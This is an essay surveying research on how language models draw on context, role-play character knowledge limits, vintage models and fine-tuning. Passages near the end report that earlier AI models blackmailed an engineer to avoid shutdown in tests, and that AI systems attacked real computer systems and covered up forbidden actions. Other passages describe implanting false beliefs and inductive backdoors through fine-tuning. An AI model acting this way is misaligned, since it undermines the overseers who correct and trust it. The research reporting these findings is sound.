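| I had porridge this morning | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

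With room for only two entries, Tam would remember the flood and the baby and answer that the bridge is out. He would miss the diary entry about the carpenters, which is his best clue that the bridge might not be out. A formula that works well on average can still leave out the entry needed to answer a particular question.

From time to time, the characters also drew conclusions from their diaries and stored them as further entries, which Park and colleagues called reflections. Based on interviews with the characters, 100 human judges found the full system more believable than versions without reflection or planning. They also preferred its answers to those of people hired to play the characters.

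Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Insights*, developed this idea of storing conclusions. They argue that most current memory systems record neutral facts, whereas a person remembers what the facts meant to them. For example, a psychologist who hears about someone's late-night gaming might remember it as a sign of exhaustion. In their system, DualMem, a small model reads the conversation in chunks and records the facts. It then adds how the persona would interpret them, unless there is too little evidence. When a later question leads the system to retrieve one of these interpretations, it also retrieves the facts behind it.

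In one example of DualMem's use, a Ms Zhang has stopped going to community activities. Earlier in the conversation, it came out that she had missed choir because of treatment for tuberculosis and that her neighbours had been avoiding her. An ordinary memory system retrieved facts about the illness, and the counsellor using it suggested that she might still be recovering. With DualMem, the counsellor suggested that she was worried about how people saw her.

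Zhang and colleagues generated 2,052 personas and more than 20,000 questions to test DualMem. They checked whether the ten entries each system retrieved included the ones needed for each question. DualMem did slightly better than the best existing system on facts (0.77 against 0.74) and far better on interpretations (0.73 against 0.41). The effect on the conversation was smaller. An AI judge rated DualMem's replies 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.01 for the best existing system and 3.76 with no memory.

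The test suits the method because the researchers had an AI model write each persona's interpretation first and then invent facts to fit it. In real life, the interpretation could be wrong, and Ms Zhang might just be tired. A counsellor given only the facts could reconsider them each time, but a stored interpretation reappears in later conversations as if it were already known to be true. Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems may make confident psychological statements without enough evidence.

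### Reading an instruction as a new employee would

Deployed assistants need background to understand their instructions as well as questions, because companies often write instructions without giving reasons. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt includes the line "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to."

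Out of context, an airline's instruction not to discuss the weather could look like an order to withhold something passengers need. Anthropic asks Claude to read it as a new employee would. Given this instruction by a manager, the employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want its staff to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays. The employee would then tell any customer who asked that they can't discuss the weather.

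This is Grice's reasoning applied to a workplace. We make sense of the passer-by's remark about a garage by assuming he was trying to help, and of the rule by assuming the airline is running a normal business. Guessing the rule's purpose also helps with cases it doesn't mention. A passenger who asks whether to pack a raincoat for Lisbon is asking about the weather, but a reply would hardly sound like a prediction about flights. An employee might still refuse to answer, to be safe, but would see that the two cases differ.

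Anthropic wants Claude to trust a company's instructions as an employee would, but to give the company less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do. Whatever the company's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so they can ask elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

In another of the constitution's examples, the system prompt tells Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The company may have cared about formality and forgotten that some customers don't speak English, or it may have wanted English even for those customers. If nothing else in the prompt makes clear which it meant, Claude might answer formally in both English and French.

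The system prompt can also change how far Claude should believe a user. For example, a user might say that they are a nurse and will sometimes ask about medications and possible overdoses. If the system prompt says that the assistant works with intensive-care teams, Claude should be more willing to answer. If it warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable, Claude should probably decline. If it says that Claude is a coding assistant, Claude should hesitate and point to better resources. The user's words mean the same in each case, but the background changes how likely the user is to be a nurse and how bad a mistake would be.

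OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In the 2025 version of its document, contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history could already override the weakest rules, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The company published a new version on 29 October 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should now work out what people intend and value rather than simply follow instructions literally. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the ranking of instructions by source stayed much the same.

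Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports OpenAI's view that models fail in unforeseen situations if they follow instructions word for word, but become paternalistic if they secretly decide what people really want. One remedy is for the model to tell the user what it has guessed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers who once mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may take that into account, provided it says so and lets the user correct it. These documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the aims it has set.

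### Facts about the user

The preference for predictable hours is the user's, since the assistant has no working hours. But a persona for the assistant and a note about the user are both just text in the input, so a sentence such as "a retired nurse from Leeds who dislikes long answers" could describe either. If it is a persona, the model should speak as a nurse; if it describes the user, the model should keep its answers short and perhaps skip explaining what a drip is.

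In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built more than 740,000 profiles of imaginary users to make training conversations more varied. The profiles cover age, job, native language and typing habits. One model receives a profile and rewrites a user's message as that person would have typed it. Another receives the same profile while answering, as a description of the person it is talking to.

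ChatGPT used to store separate facts about its users, often at their request. Since June 2026 it has instead written and updated a prose profile in the background, divided into categories such as work and travel. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the system retrieves facts correctly 82.8% of the time, up from 67.9% in 2025. It scores 75.1% on keeping its information up to date, up from 52.2%, so it may still recommend restaurants in a city the user has left.

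A model can use such notes to work out what a user means. In one of OpenAI's examples, which Clubic recounts, a user asks for a marketing plan, and the model should remember from earlier conversations which three restaurants the plan is for. In another, a user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model should check whether they mean it, but if they order cupcakes for their child's class, it should just place the order, because the earlier request was only about impulse orders.

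A model shouldn't always use what it knows about a user. If a user who has confided that she is pregnant asks for an email to colleagues about changing the restaurant, the email should mention only dietary restrictions. The model also shouldn't adopt the user's views. Someone who has described themselves as a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision, unless they have asked for a partisan account.

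### Why the rest stays in the model

None of these methods takes knowledge away from the model, and the reason lies in how it turns its calculations into words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, s, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here exp(s) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power s, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Background can only raise or lower the scores, and since exp(s) is always positive, every token keeps some probability.

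Suppose a reply about the bridge has reached a point where the next word could be "river" or "dentist", and that without any background the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of "river". If Tam's persona widens the gap between the two scores by 5, it multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148, which takes them to roughly 3,000 to 1. "Dentist" is now very unlikely. But if the visitor adds that it hurts to chew, the scores change again and "dentist" may come out ahead. The groundskeeper who gave sales talks one chance in a thousand could recover in the same way. (Developers can also ban particular tokens outright, which keeps a word out of the reply, but the model can still express the idea in other words.)

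This helps an assistant that is supposed to find out what people mean, but it is a nuisance for a character with limited knowledge. One resident of Smallville was called Adam Smith, and a neighbour said he had written *The Wealth of Nations*, although this was not in the town's records. The language model's training data included the eighteenth-century economist of that name, and the neighbour's description and diary did not stop the model from using that information.

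Telling the observatory clerk never to mention laptops will usually keep the word out of his replies, but it also adds the word to the model's input.

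## Can a background be trained into the model itself?

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on nothing but old text. The AI researcher Owain Evans called these *vintage* models. They don't need an instruction to avoid mentioning laptops, for example, because laptops don't appear in their training text. Other groups fine-tune a finished modern model, which means training it further, so that a character, a fact or a set of values is stored in the weights instead of the prompt. Fine-tuning is much cheaper and the model keeps its modern abilities, but it also keeps most of its modern knowledge.

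### talkie, a model from 1930

The best-documented vintage model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The training text stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published up to then.

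To measure the effect of restricting the training data, they also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation, but on recent web pages. The twin did better on standard tests, partly because many of the questions require a modern education. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. On basic language understanding and arithmetic, talkie performed about as well as its twin.

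Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from the mix of subjects in old print and from bad scanning. Every page had to be transcribed from paper, and older scanning software garbles many of them. In their experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from text transcribed by this software as from text typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text.

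### Testing what a vintage model doesn't know

One way to check a cutoff is to measure how much a description of an event surprises the model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

P(description) is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and a byte is roughly one letter. A surprise of 1 means each letter is, on average, as hard to guess as a coin toss. Levine and colleagues measured surprise for nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

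*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. For talkie, the average was 1.14 bits per letter before the cutoff and 1.61 after it. Over a description of 60 letters, the difference adds up to 28 bits, which makes the later description about 270 million times less probable.

Still, a model can be surprised by an event and know something about it. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked several vintage models about 1,744 of the events directly, and had a modern model judge whether each answer contained anything correct that wasn't already in the question. One of the models was their own TypewriterLM, which they had trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Another was TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. These are the results for the versions with the fullest training in conversation:

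| Model | Weights | Knew something about events before its cutoff | Knew something about events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM has the best result in the last column, but only because it has learned almost no facts. A wrong answer about Hiroshima would not be evidence of a cutoff, because the model would also get a question about Waterloo wrong. It has also picked up at least one modern phrase, "Digitized by Google", from the scanned books it was trained on.

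A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, which, unlike talkie and TimeCapsuleLLM, lets a historian put the same remark to models with different cutoffs. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on similar models for Polish, it is a family of models with 4 billion weights each, trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A model with a 1913 cutoff, for example, ought to interpret "before the war" differently from one with a 1946 cutoff.

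### How the future gets into old text

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an early version of talkie answered Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the office in 1932, and listed some of the laws he signed. The released version also knows a little about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had tried to prevent this by using a program to discard documents that contained telltale sequences of words. But later text can still get through because library catalogues contain wrong dates, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes.

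Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records, which often date a journal by the year it began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so its twentieth-century volumes passed the filter, and an early version of the model could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Old Chinese books are even harder to date, because the open collections don't give years of publication. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, tried to train a model on text from before 1840 and began by dating each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. That method placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, the model added the next one, which began in 1851.

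Liu then had a modern language model sort the books by title and opening text, and deleted suspicious paragraphs. A search for signs of later editing that the clean-up hadn't checked for still found many, including 2,741 notes in a medical classic by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this later text. So a vintage model can pass every test its makers think of and still have been trained on text from after its period.

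Even so, these leaks are small compared with what a modern model can draw on when prompted to play a character. The training data for talkie included only a few fragments about the United Nations, far less than a modern model's.

### Teaching a 1930 model to converse

Post-training normally relies on sample conversations with an assistant, and no such conversations exist from 1930. Using modern ones would teach the model modern facts and manners.

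Levine and colleagues instead took questions and answers from reference works with a regular layout, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. One was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859. Training on these made talkie answer when spoken to, but it didn't follow instructions well. They then had it practise on a variety of requests, while a modern Claude model judged which replies were better. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

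The modern judge used in this stage led an earlier version of talkie to answer in numbered lists, like a web article. The model's standard for a good answer therefore came partly from 2026, even if the knowledge in its weights still dated from 1930. The judge also affects interpretation, because rewarding certain replies rewards certain ways of interpreting the question.

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring each reply in TypewriterLM's training conversations to use only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the first thousand questions to go with these replies, people checked them, and TypewriterLM then learned to write the rest. TypewriterLM followed instructions roughly as well as GPT-1900, a vintage model whose maker had used freely written modern replies. But TypewriterLM is much smaller than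 talkie, so the comparison doesn't show how well the rule would work in a larger model.

Unlike a person of its period, a vintage model also can't identify the date. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* quotes Duvenaud as saying that talkie has no system prompt and, as far as the team can tell, can't determine its own cutoff. Its output does suit 1930, including a claim that talking pictures were overrated and a prediction that they would never replace silent films.

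### Do vintage models read words in their older senses?

The observatory clerk example depends on whether the model interprets "computer" as a person. The vintage model talkie probably does, because it learned the word from text in which computers were mostly people. But most tests of vintage models cover events, and a model could have no information about events after 1930 and still be poor at interpreting what somebody says.

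Luo and colleagues made a small start on this by asking TypewriterLM for the meanings of nine words whose use changed during the Industrial Revolution. For "train", "wheel", "traffic" and "gear", the answers related to railways or transport. The model described a wheel, for example, as a disk turned by a locomotive. For the other five words, it favoured older meanings. It described a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and related "matches" to competition rather than to lighting a fire.

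People in 1913 used matches to light things, so they would have disagreed about the matches. TypewriterLM's text begins in 1700, so it mixes two centuries of usage, and a cutoff excludes only later meanings. Luo and colleagues call the test preliminary. It also involves defining words, which is different from, and easier than, working out what a word means in a remark. A better test might give "Our computer died this morning" to talkie and its modern twin and compare their responses.

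In one of two examples that Liu picked from fourteen prompts, the contaminated model and the cleaned-up one each completed a sentence explaining "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century Chinese term for a train. The contaminated model wrote that this is what people now call a train. The cleaned-up model wrote that the carriage gets its name from having the force of fire. Without later knowledge, it could only work from the parts of the word, as a reader who had never heard of trains would.

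Some indirect evidence comes from a test in which models choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the questions in the style of the 1800s, so that someone baking cookies might bake biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and GPT-1900's from 32% to 36%, while talkie's hardly changed. The score of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%. So most models trained on a period's language do seem to do better with it. But Qwen3-4B still scored slightly higher than talkie on the rewritten questions, with less than a third as many weights.

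### Training a character into a modern model

For most characters there isn't enough text to train a model from scratch. The letters of one observatory clerk might fill a book, but training talkie took the equivalent of millions of books. So developers who want a particular character usually fine-tune a model that can already converse.

*Character-LLM* (2023), by Shao and colleagues, was an early and influential attempt. They collected facts about historical and fictional people, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Hermione Granger, and had a language model turn the facts into scenes from each character's life, with both thoughts and dialogue. They then fine-tuned a separate small model on each character's scenes. In interviews scored by ChatGPT, these models generally stayed closer to their characters than models of similar size that had only a prompt.

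Shao and colleagues realised that a model trained to play Beethoven would still know about computers. They added scenes, called protective scenes, in which the character is baffled by a question about something it couldn't have heard of. These teach the model to act baffled, and the behaviour can carry over to questions that no scene included, but they don't remove what the model knows about computers.

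Liu makes the same distinction about MonadGPT, a modern model fine-tuned on old texts, which has no cutoff in Liu's sense. Liu also cites Underwood and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that neither prompting nor fine-tuning gets rid of anachronism.

### Documents from a world where the fact is true

Character-LLM's scenes teach a model how someone behaves. Another method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, is meant to change what the model treats as true. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages, research papers and other documents that take an invented fact for granted. Developers then train the target model on these documents as they would in pre-training.

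In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such a belief goes, using 24 false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared synthetic documents with the most convincing of twenty system prompts and with a technique that directly edits the weights connected with a particular fact. They looked for three signs that the model had really absorbed a fact.

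A model that believes cakes need a hotter oven should use that belief even when the question isn't about cakes. To test this, the researchers asked models to write software for a smart oven, discuss safety in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted model and the one trained on documents usually gave answers that fitted the false fact. Direct editing worked badly because it could change one statement without changing what follows from it.

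A model that believes something should also keep that belief when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued with it for four turns. The prompted model often gave up its belief, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made hardly any difference.

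The last sign was in the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether the model was processing a true or a false statement. Once the model had been trained on documents, the probes mostly classed the invented fact as true and the real one as false. Prompting had a similar effect. A stricter probe, built to catch implanted facts, still picked out most of them, but not the most plausible.

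The results were worst for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law) would use the cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The observatory clerk is likely to have the same problem, because "It is 1890" conflicts with far more of what a modern model has learned than a false oven temperature does. Synthetic documents are probably better suited to teaching a model that a bridge is out in a fictional town than to teaching it that the year is 1890.

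A newer method, described in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents while showing it the relevant facts in a marked block of the system prompt. This is meant to teach the model to treat whatever is in that block as settled, so a developer can later insert new facts without more training. The model believed such facts more firmly than an ordinary model given them in a prompt. But when someone pushed back over several turns, it gave them up more easily than models that had each learned one fact from 10,000 documents.

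### Old bird names and an unexpected century

The cake experiment changed roughly what the researchers wanted to change, but a little fine-tuning can change much more. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a modern model to answer questions about birds with species names that were current in the nineteenth century but are no longer used. The training data included no dates and no instructions to play a part. Yet when asked about unrelated subjects, the model often answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

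A possible explanation is that the training answers fit two kinds of speaker, one who uses old names for birds but is otherwise modern, and one who belongs to the nineteenth century. Pre-training text contains far more speakers of the second kind. If fine-tuning selects among characters that the model can already produce, as Marks and colleagues suggest, then old bird names are strong evidence for a character from the past.

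A few hundred words of training changed which century the model seemed to be in, and no list of forbidden topics that short could do the same. But the change was unreliable, and the model still had its modern knowledge. Both are problems for a developer who wants an observatory clerk. The developer also doesn't choose what else the model learns from the bird names. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that each matched Hitler's biography but were harmless on their own and didn't identify him. The model put them together and took on his persona, including his views.

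Fine-tuning a museum guide on real letters from 1890 might therefore give it the period's opinions about women and foreigners as well as the vocabulary. Vintage models have the same problem, as Levine and colleagues warn about talkie. A historian may want those opinions included, since they affected how people of the time understood each other, but a museum probably doesn't want its guide to express them to visitors.

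### Whether a trained character carries over to new situations

The assistant itself is the character that companies work hardest to train into a model. Anthropic wants Claude to follow its constitution in situations that nobody foresaw. In one set of tests, a fictional company was about to shut the model down, and some earlier Claude models used information they had found to blackmail the engineer in charge. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training this behavior out of them.

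Training a model on about 10,000 examples of resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three kinds of test. When the model also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers then tried training material less like the test, in which a user has the dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself is never tempted. This worked as well as the explained examples and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broad audit of its behaviour, which training on near-copies of the test had not achieved.

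Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on synthetic documents about its constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. When they rewrote the documents as questions and answers, the model retained less of the content. They suggest that models learn facts about the world mainly from documents, whereas a conversation may only teach the model what its character tends to say. The improvement from documents also persisted through later rounds of training.

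These results suggest that a trained background can affect more than the cases in the training set. But there are signs that models don't fully adopt the character. One of the older models behaved worse in a test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", so they didn't always answer as Claude despite having learned a good deal about it.

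Lindsey (2026) took a gloomier view in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey said that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

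I don't think the two accounts conflict as much as they seem to.

Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training material and singled out those whose effects spread furthest, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. The effects of the Kutasov team's first attempt, which used 10,000 examples of resisting temptation, barely spread at all, and those of the bird names spread much too far. In each case, the developers could not tell from the training material alone how much of the model's behaviour it would change.

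### Cost, completeness and side effects

Training a small model from scratch is less expensive than it sounds. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes building one with 340 million weights and a cutoff of 1900 for about $80. The project took three months of daily work, most of it on the text. Liu's model, nearly three times as large, took 21 hours on a single chip. A model that can hold a decent conversation needs far more text and computing, and old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, but text for a narrower background, such as one country in one decade, would run out much sooner.

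This approach also makes the model much less capable. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, talkie scored about the same on everyday scenes as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with about an eighth as many weights. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to know how a text might have struck a reader in 1930, but probably not to a game studio, whose players expect a character to follow a complicated conversation.

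Synthetic documents avoid this loss because the developer starts with a capable modern model. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of them to teach a single fact, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the new fact in reply to unrelated questions. For example, a ferryman character trained without these measures might mention that the bridge is out when someone asks about the weather.

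A fact trained into a model's weights is hard to remove. For example, a character trained to know that carpenters are at work would still believe it after they had finished. Anything that changes during a game or a working day therefore still belongs in the prompt or the world state. Training suits the parts of a background that stay the same, such as a character's manner, profession or period.

Only training from scratch comes close to keeping knowledge out completely, but it sets one cutoff date for the whole model, so it can't give two characters in the same room different knowledge. If talkie plays the observatory clerk of 1890, its weights contain forty years of knowledge the clerk couldn't have, including the First World War, and its developer again has to tell the model to ignore it.

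## Can a model hold back what its character could not know?

The model playing the clerk has to ignore two kinds of information. Its knowledge of laptops and the First World War is in its weights. The letter the clerk hasn't opened may be in its input, because software copied it there along with everything else in the room. *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (2024) sorts the requests a character should refuse in a similar way, by whether they conflict with knowledge in the model's context or in its weights.

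A character's *knowledge boundary* separates what it could know from what it couldn't, and a reply that uses information from beyond that boundary is a *leak*. Researchers usually test for leaks by asking the character a question it shouldn't be able to answer.

### Harry Potter's future and Marie Curie's husband

Early tests used questions such as whether Beethoven could write Python code, where almost any knowledgeable answer is obviously wrong. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) made the task harder by placing characters from four series of novels at a particular moment in their stories. In one of its 10,895 questions, an interviewer asks Harry Potter, in his first year at school, how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school. That happens a year later, so he should not know about it.

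The prompt told the model what point in the story it was at and not to mention anything later. GPT-4o followed this instruction on only 46% of questions about the future, though it scored 90% on events the character had witnessed. None of the standard prompting methods got any of the four models above 51%. Looking up passages from the books without regard to their dates made GPT-4 worse, presumably because it often supplied the scene being asked about, which Harry hadn't lived through yet.

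Ahn and colleagues then added a step before the reply, in which the model worked out when the scene in the question took place and whether the character was there. If the scene was in the character's future, a note in the prompt said so. This raised GPT-4o's score on questions about the future from 46% to 94.5%. The model could evidently identify which book each scene came from, but it seldom used this information without a separate step. Its score on witnessed events fell slightly, to 83%, because the extra step sometimes made mistakes. An AI judge also rated the more ignorant characters as slightly less true to their personalities, apparently because it gave higher ratings to characters who talked freely. A developer who relied on such a judge to improve a character could end up rewarding it for revealing things it shouldn't know.

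In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) treated a character's death as the limit of what the character could know. Four models played 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993 and answered questions about American presidents. When the answer depended on events after the character's death, Llama 3.1 declined 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while the other two models almost never did. In some replies, the model declined and then answered anyway. In one, Marie Curie says she doesn't know who the 46th president is, asks her husband, and reports that it is Joe Biden.

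Refusals also increased only gradually in the years after a character's death, as if the models were not using a precise cutoff date. Probes of Llama's internal activity could detect whether a person was dead nearly every time when the model was discussing them, but only about 85% of the time when it was playing them. Adding the year of death to the prompt, with an instruction to compare it with the date in the question, raised Llama's refusals by 75.5 points but made its remaining answers less accurate. Role-play alone also reduced accuracy. When Llama was asked whether various artworks came out in a given year, its accuracy fell from 85% to 39% when it was playing somebody. Enforcing a limit on what a character knows can therefore make the model less accurate about things the character should know.

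The basic prompt in this study named the character but gave no rule about the limits of its knowledge. Someone who asks Marilyn Monroe about current politics may want her to have an opinion, and Bai and colleagues accept that the right behaviour is an open question. The low refusal rates in their study are therefore weaker evidence of failure than those in *TimeChara*, where the prompt included such a rule.

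### Knowing the limit and keeping to it

A model could reveal something its character could not know because it doesn't notice that the character wouldn't know it, or because it notices and answers anyway. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) scored these two failures separately in *CHARM*. They chose 40 real and fictional characters, eight each from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, Korea and Indonesia, and asked the historical ones about modern inventions and about people from outside their world.

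For example, a model playing Shakespeare has to say whether it knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy from the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. Answering no, which is correct, counts towards the model's *awareness*. In a separate conversation, the model has to say who taught Harmon to play chess. Choosing "I cannot answer that question" from five options counts towards *compliance*.

| Model | Awareness | Compliance | Aware, but answered anyway |
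|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

All six models failed more often by answering despite recognising that the character could not know the answer than by answering without recognising this. To find out whether the answers came from real knowledge, Han and colleagues asked the same question again with the model playing Beth Harmon instead of Shakespeare. They call it a *parametric override*, after the parameters, or weights, that store the model's knowledge, if the model says that Shakespeare doesn't know Beth, gives the true answer as Shakespeare anyway, and gives it again as Beth. When a model recognised that the character could not know the answer but gave the true answer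 anyway, this check confirmed an override in 78% to 100% of cases for five models and in about half for Qwen3.

GPT-4o's compliance score was only 18.9%, mostly because its Shakespeare made up answers instead of admitting ignorance, which is a failure but doesn't reveal anything he couldn't know. On the 732 questions about people from outside the character's world, GPT-4o recognised the boundary but answered anyway about 570 times. It picked the true answer in only 60 of those cases, less than half as many as choosing at random among the four substantive answers would have produced. GPT-5.5 had a better overall score but leaked more, giving the true answer in 519 of the roughly 640 cases where it recognised the boundary and answered anyway.

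The newer models did much better with inventions than with people. GPT-5.5 answered despite awareness in only 4.5% of questions about things such as smartphones, against 87.8% of questions about people. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to play a clerk who mustn't know about laptops, but the wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. The question put to Shakespeare, "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?", is about his own life, while a model may take the question about Beth Harmon for a quiz question.

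The rate of answering despite awareness also differed by region. Averaged over the models, it was 58.5% for Spanish characters, 50.2% for English-speaking ones and 38.9% for Korean ones, such as King Sejong being asked about the professional gamer Faker. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about well-documented people are harder to suppress, but they treat the pattern as only a broad tendency because the rates varied so much between models. Qwen3, which comes from a Chinese company, had its lowest rate with Chinese characters, the opposite of what one would expect from this explanation.

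Asking the awareness question first, in the same conversation, raised GPT-4o's compliance on questions about people from 10.4% to 80.6%. Han and colleagues warn that the model may just have been staying consistent with its earlier "no". The reason may not matter to a developer who only wants a Shakespeare character to stop answering questions about people he could not have known about.

### The glove in the church

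A model playing Harry Potter or Shakespeare has to avoid using facts stored in its weights that the character could not know. Zhang tested facts that software had put in the input and marked as unavailable to the character. Psychologists use the term *curse of knowledge* for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less.

In one of Zhang's 480 scenes, the character is Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal town. The model's input includes a record of the scene, in which Alex says, "The glove is in the church." The record states that Mira can't hear this. Her companion asks what information she got about the item and its location. The model Qwen3.5-9B, playing Mira, replied that she had heard Alex mention that the glove is in the church, but that he wasn't speaking to her directly.

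Each scene has a second version that differs only in the hidden fact. In the second version of this scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell, and Mira reported that it was there. In a separate test, Zhang gave the model the same record and asked it, out of character, whether Mira had heard Alex, and it answered no both times.

The twins make it possible to subtract lucky guesses:

net use = share of replies with the scene's own fact − share of replies with the twin's fact

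Each of Mira's replies contained the fact from its own scene, and neither contained the fact from the twin scene, so net use for this pair is 100 − 0, or 100 points. If the model had ignored Alex and guessed "the church" both times, the guess would have matched the scene's own fact in one reply and the twin's in the other, and net use would have been 50 − 50, or zero.

Zhang ran these scenes on 11 open-weight models. Net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character doesn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear, and no model was below 45 on either. Yet most models could correctly identify what the character perceived when asked. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 did so in at least 87% of scenes, and the leak was about as large when only correct answers were counted. For unheard speech, nine reached 87%, but Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread the record,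 which accounts for part of their leaks.

Sometimes both halves of the problem appear in one reply. A character complains of not understanding a word two people are saying about some envelope, then adds that it was something about the parking lot.

The models leaked what the character couldn't know even when the companion's question did less to invite it. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what was said and 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. In further scenes with new characters, the models also leaked actions the character couldn't see (61 points) and private messages to other people (72 points).

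Leaks also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact to favour one place made them 49 to 63 points more likely to choose it. The leaks persisted after four unrelated exchanges. A character who has "overheard" the location of the glove may interpret the rest of the conversation with that in mind.

### Strong models and the layout of the page

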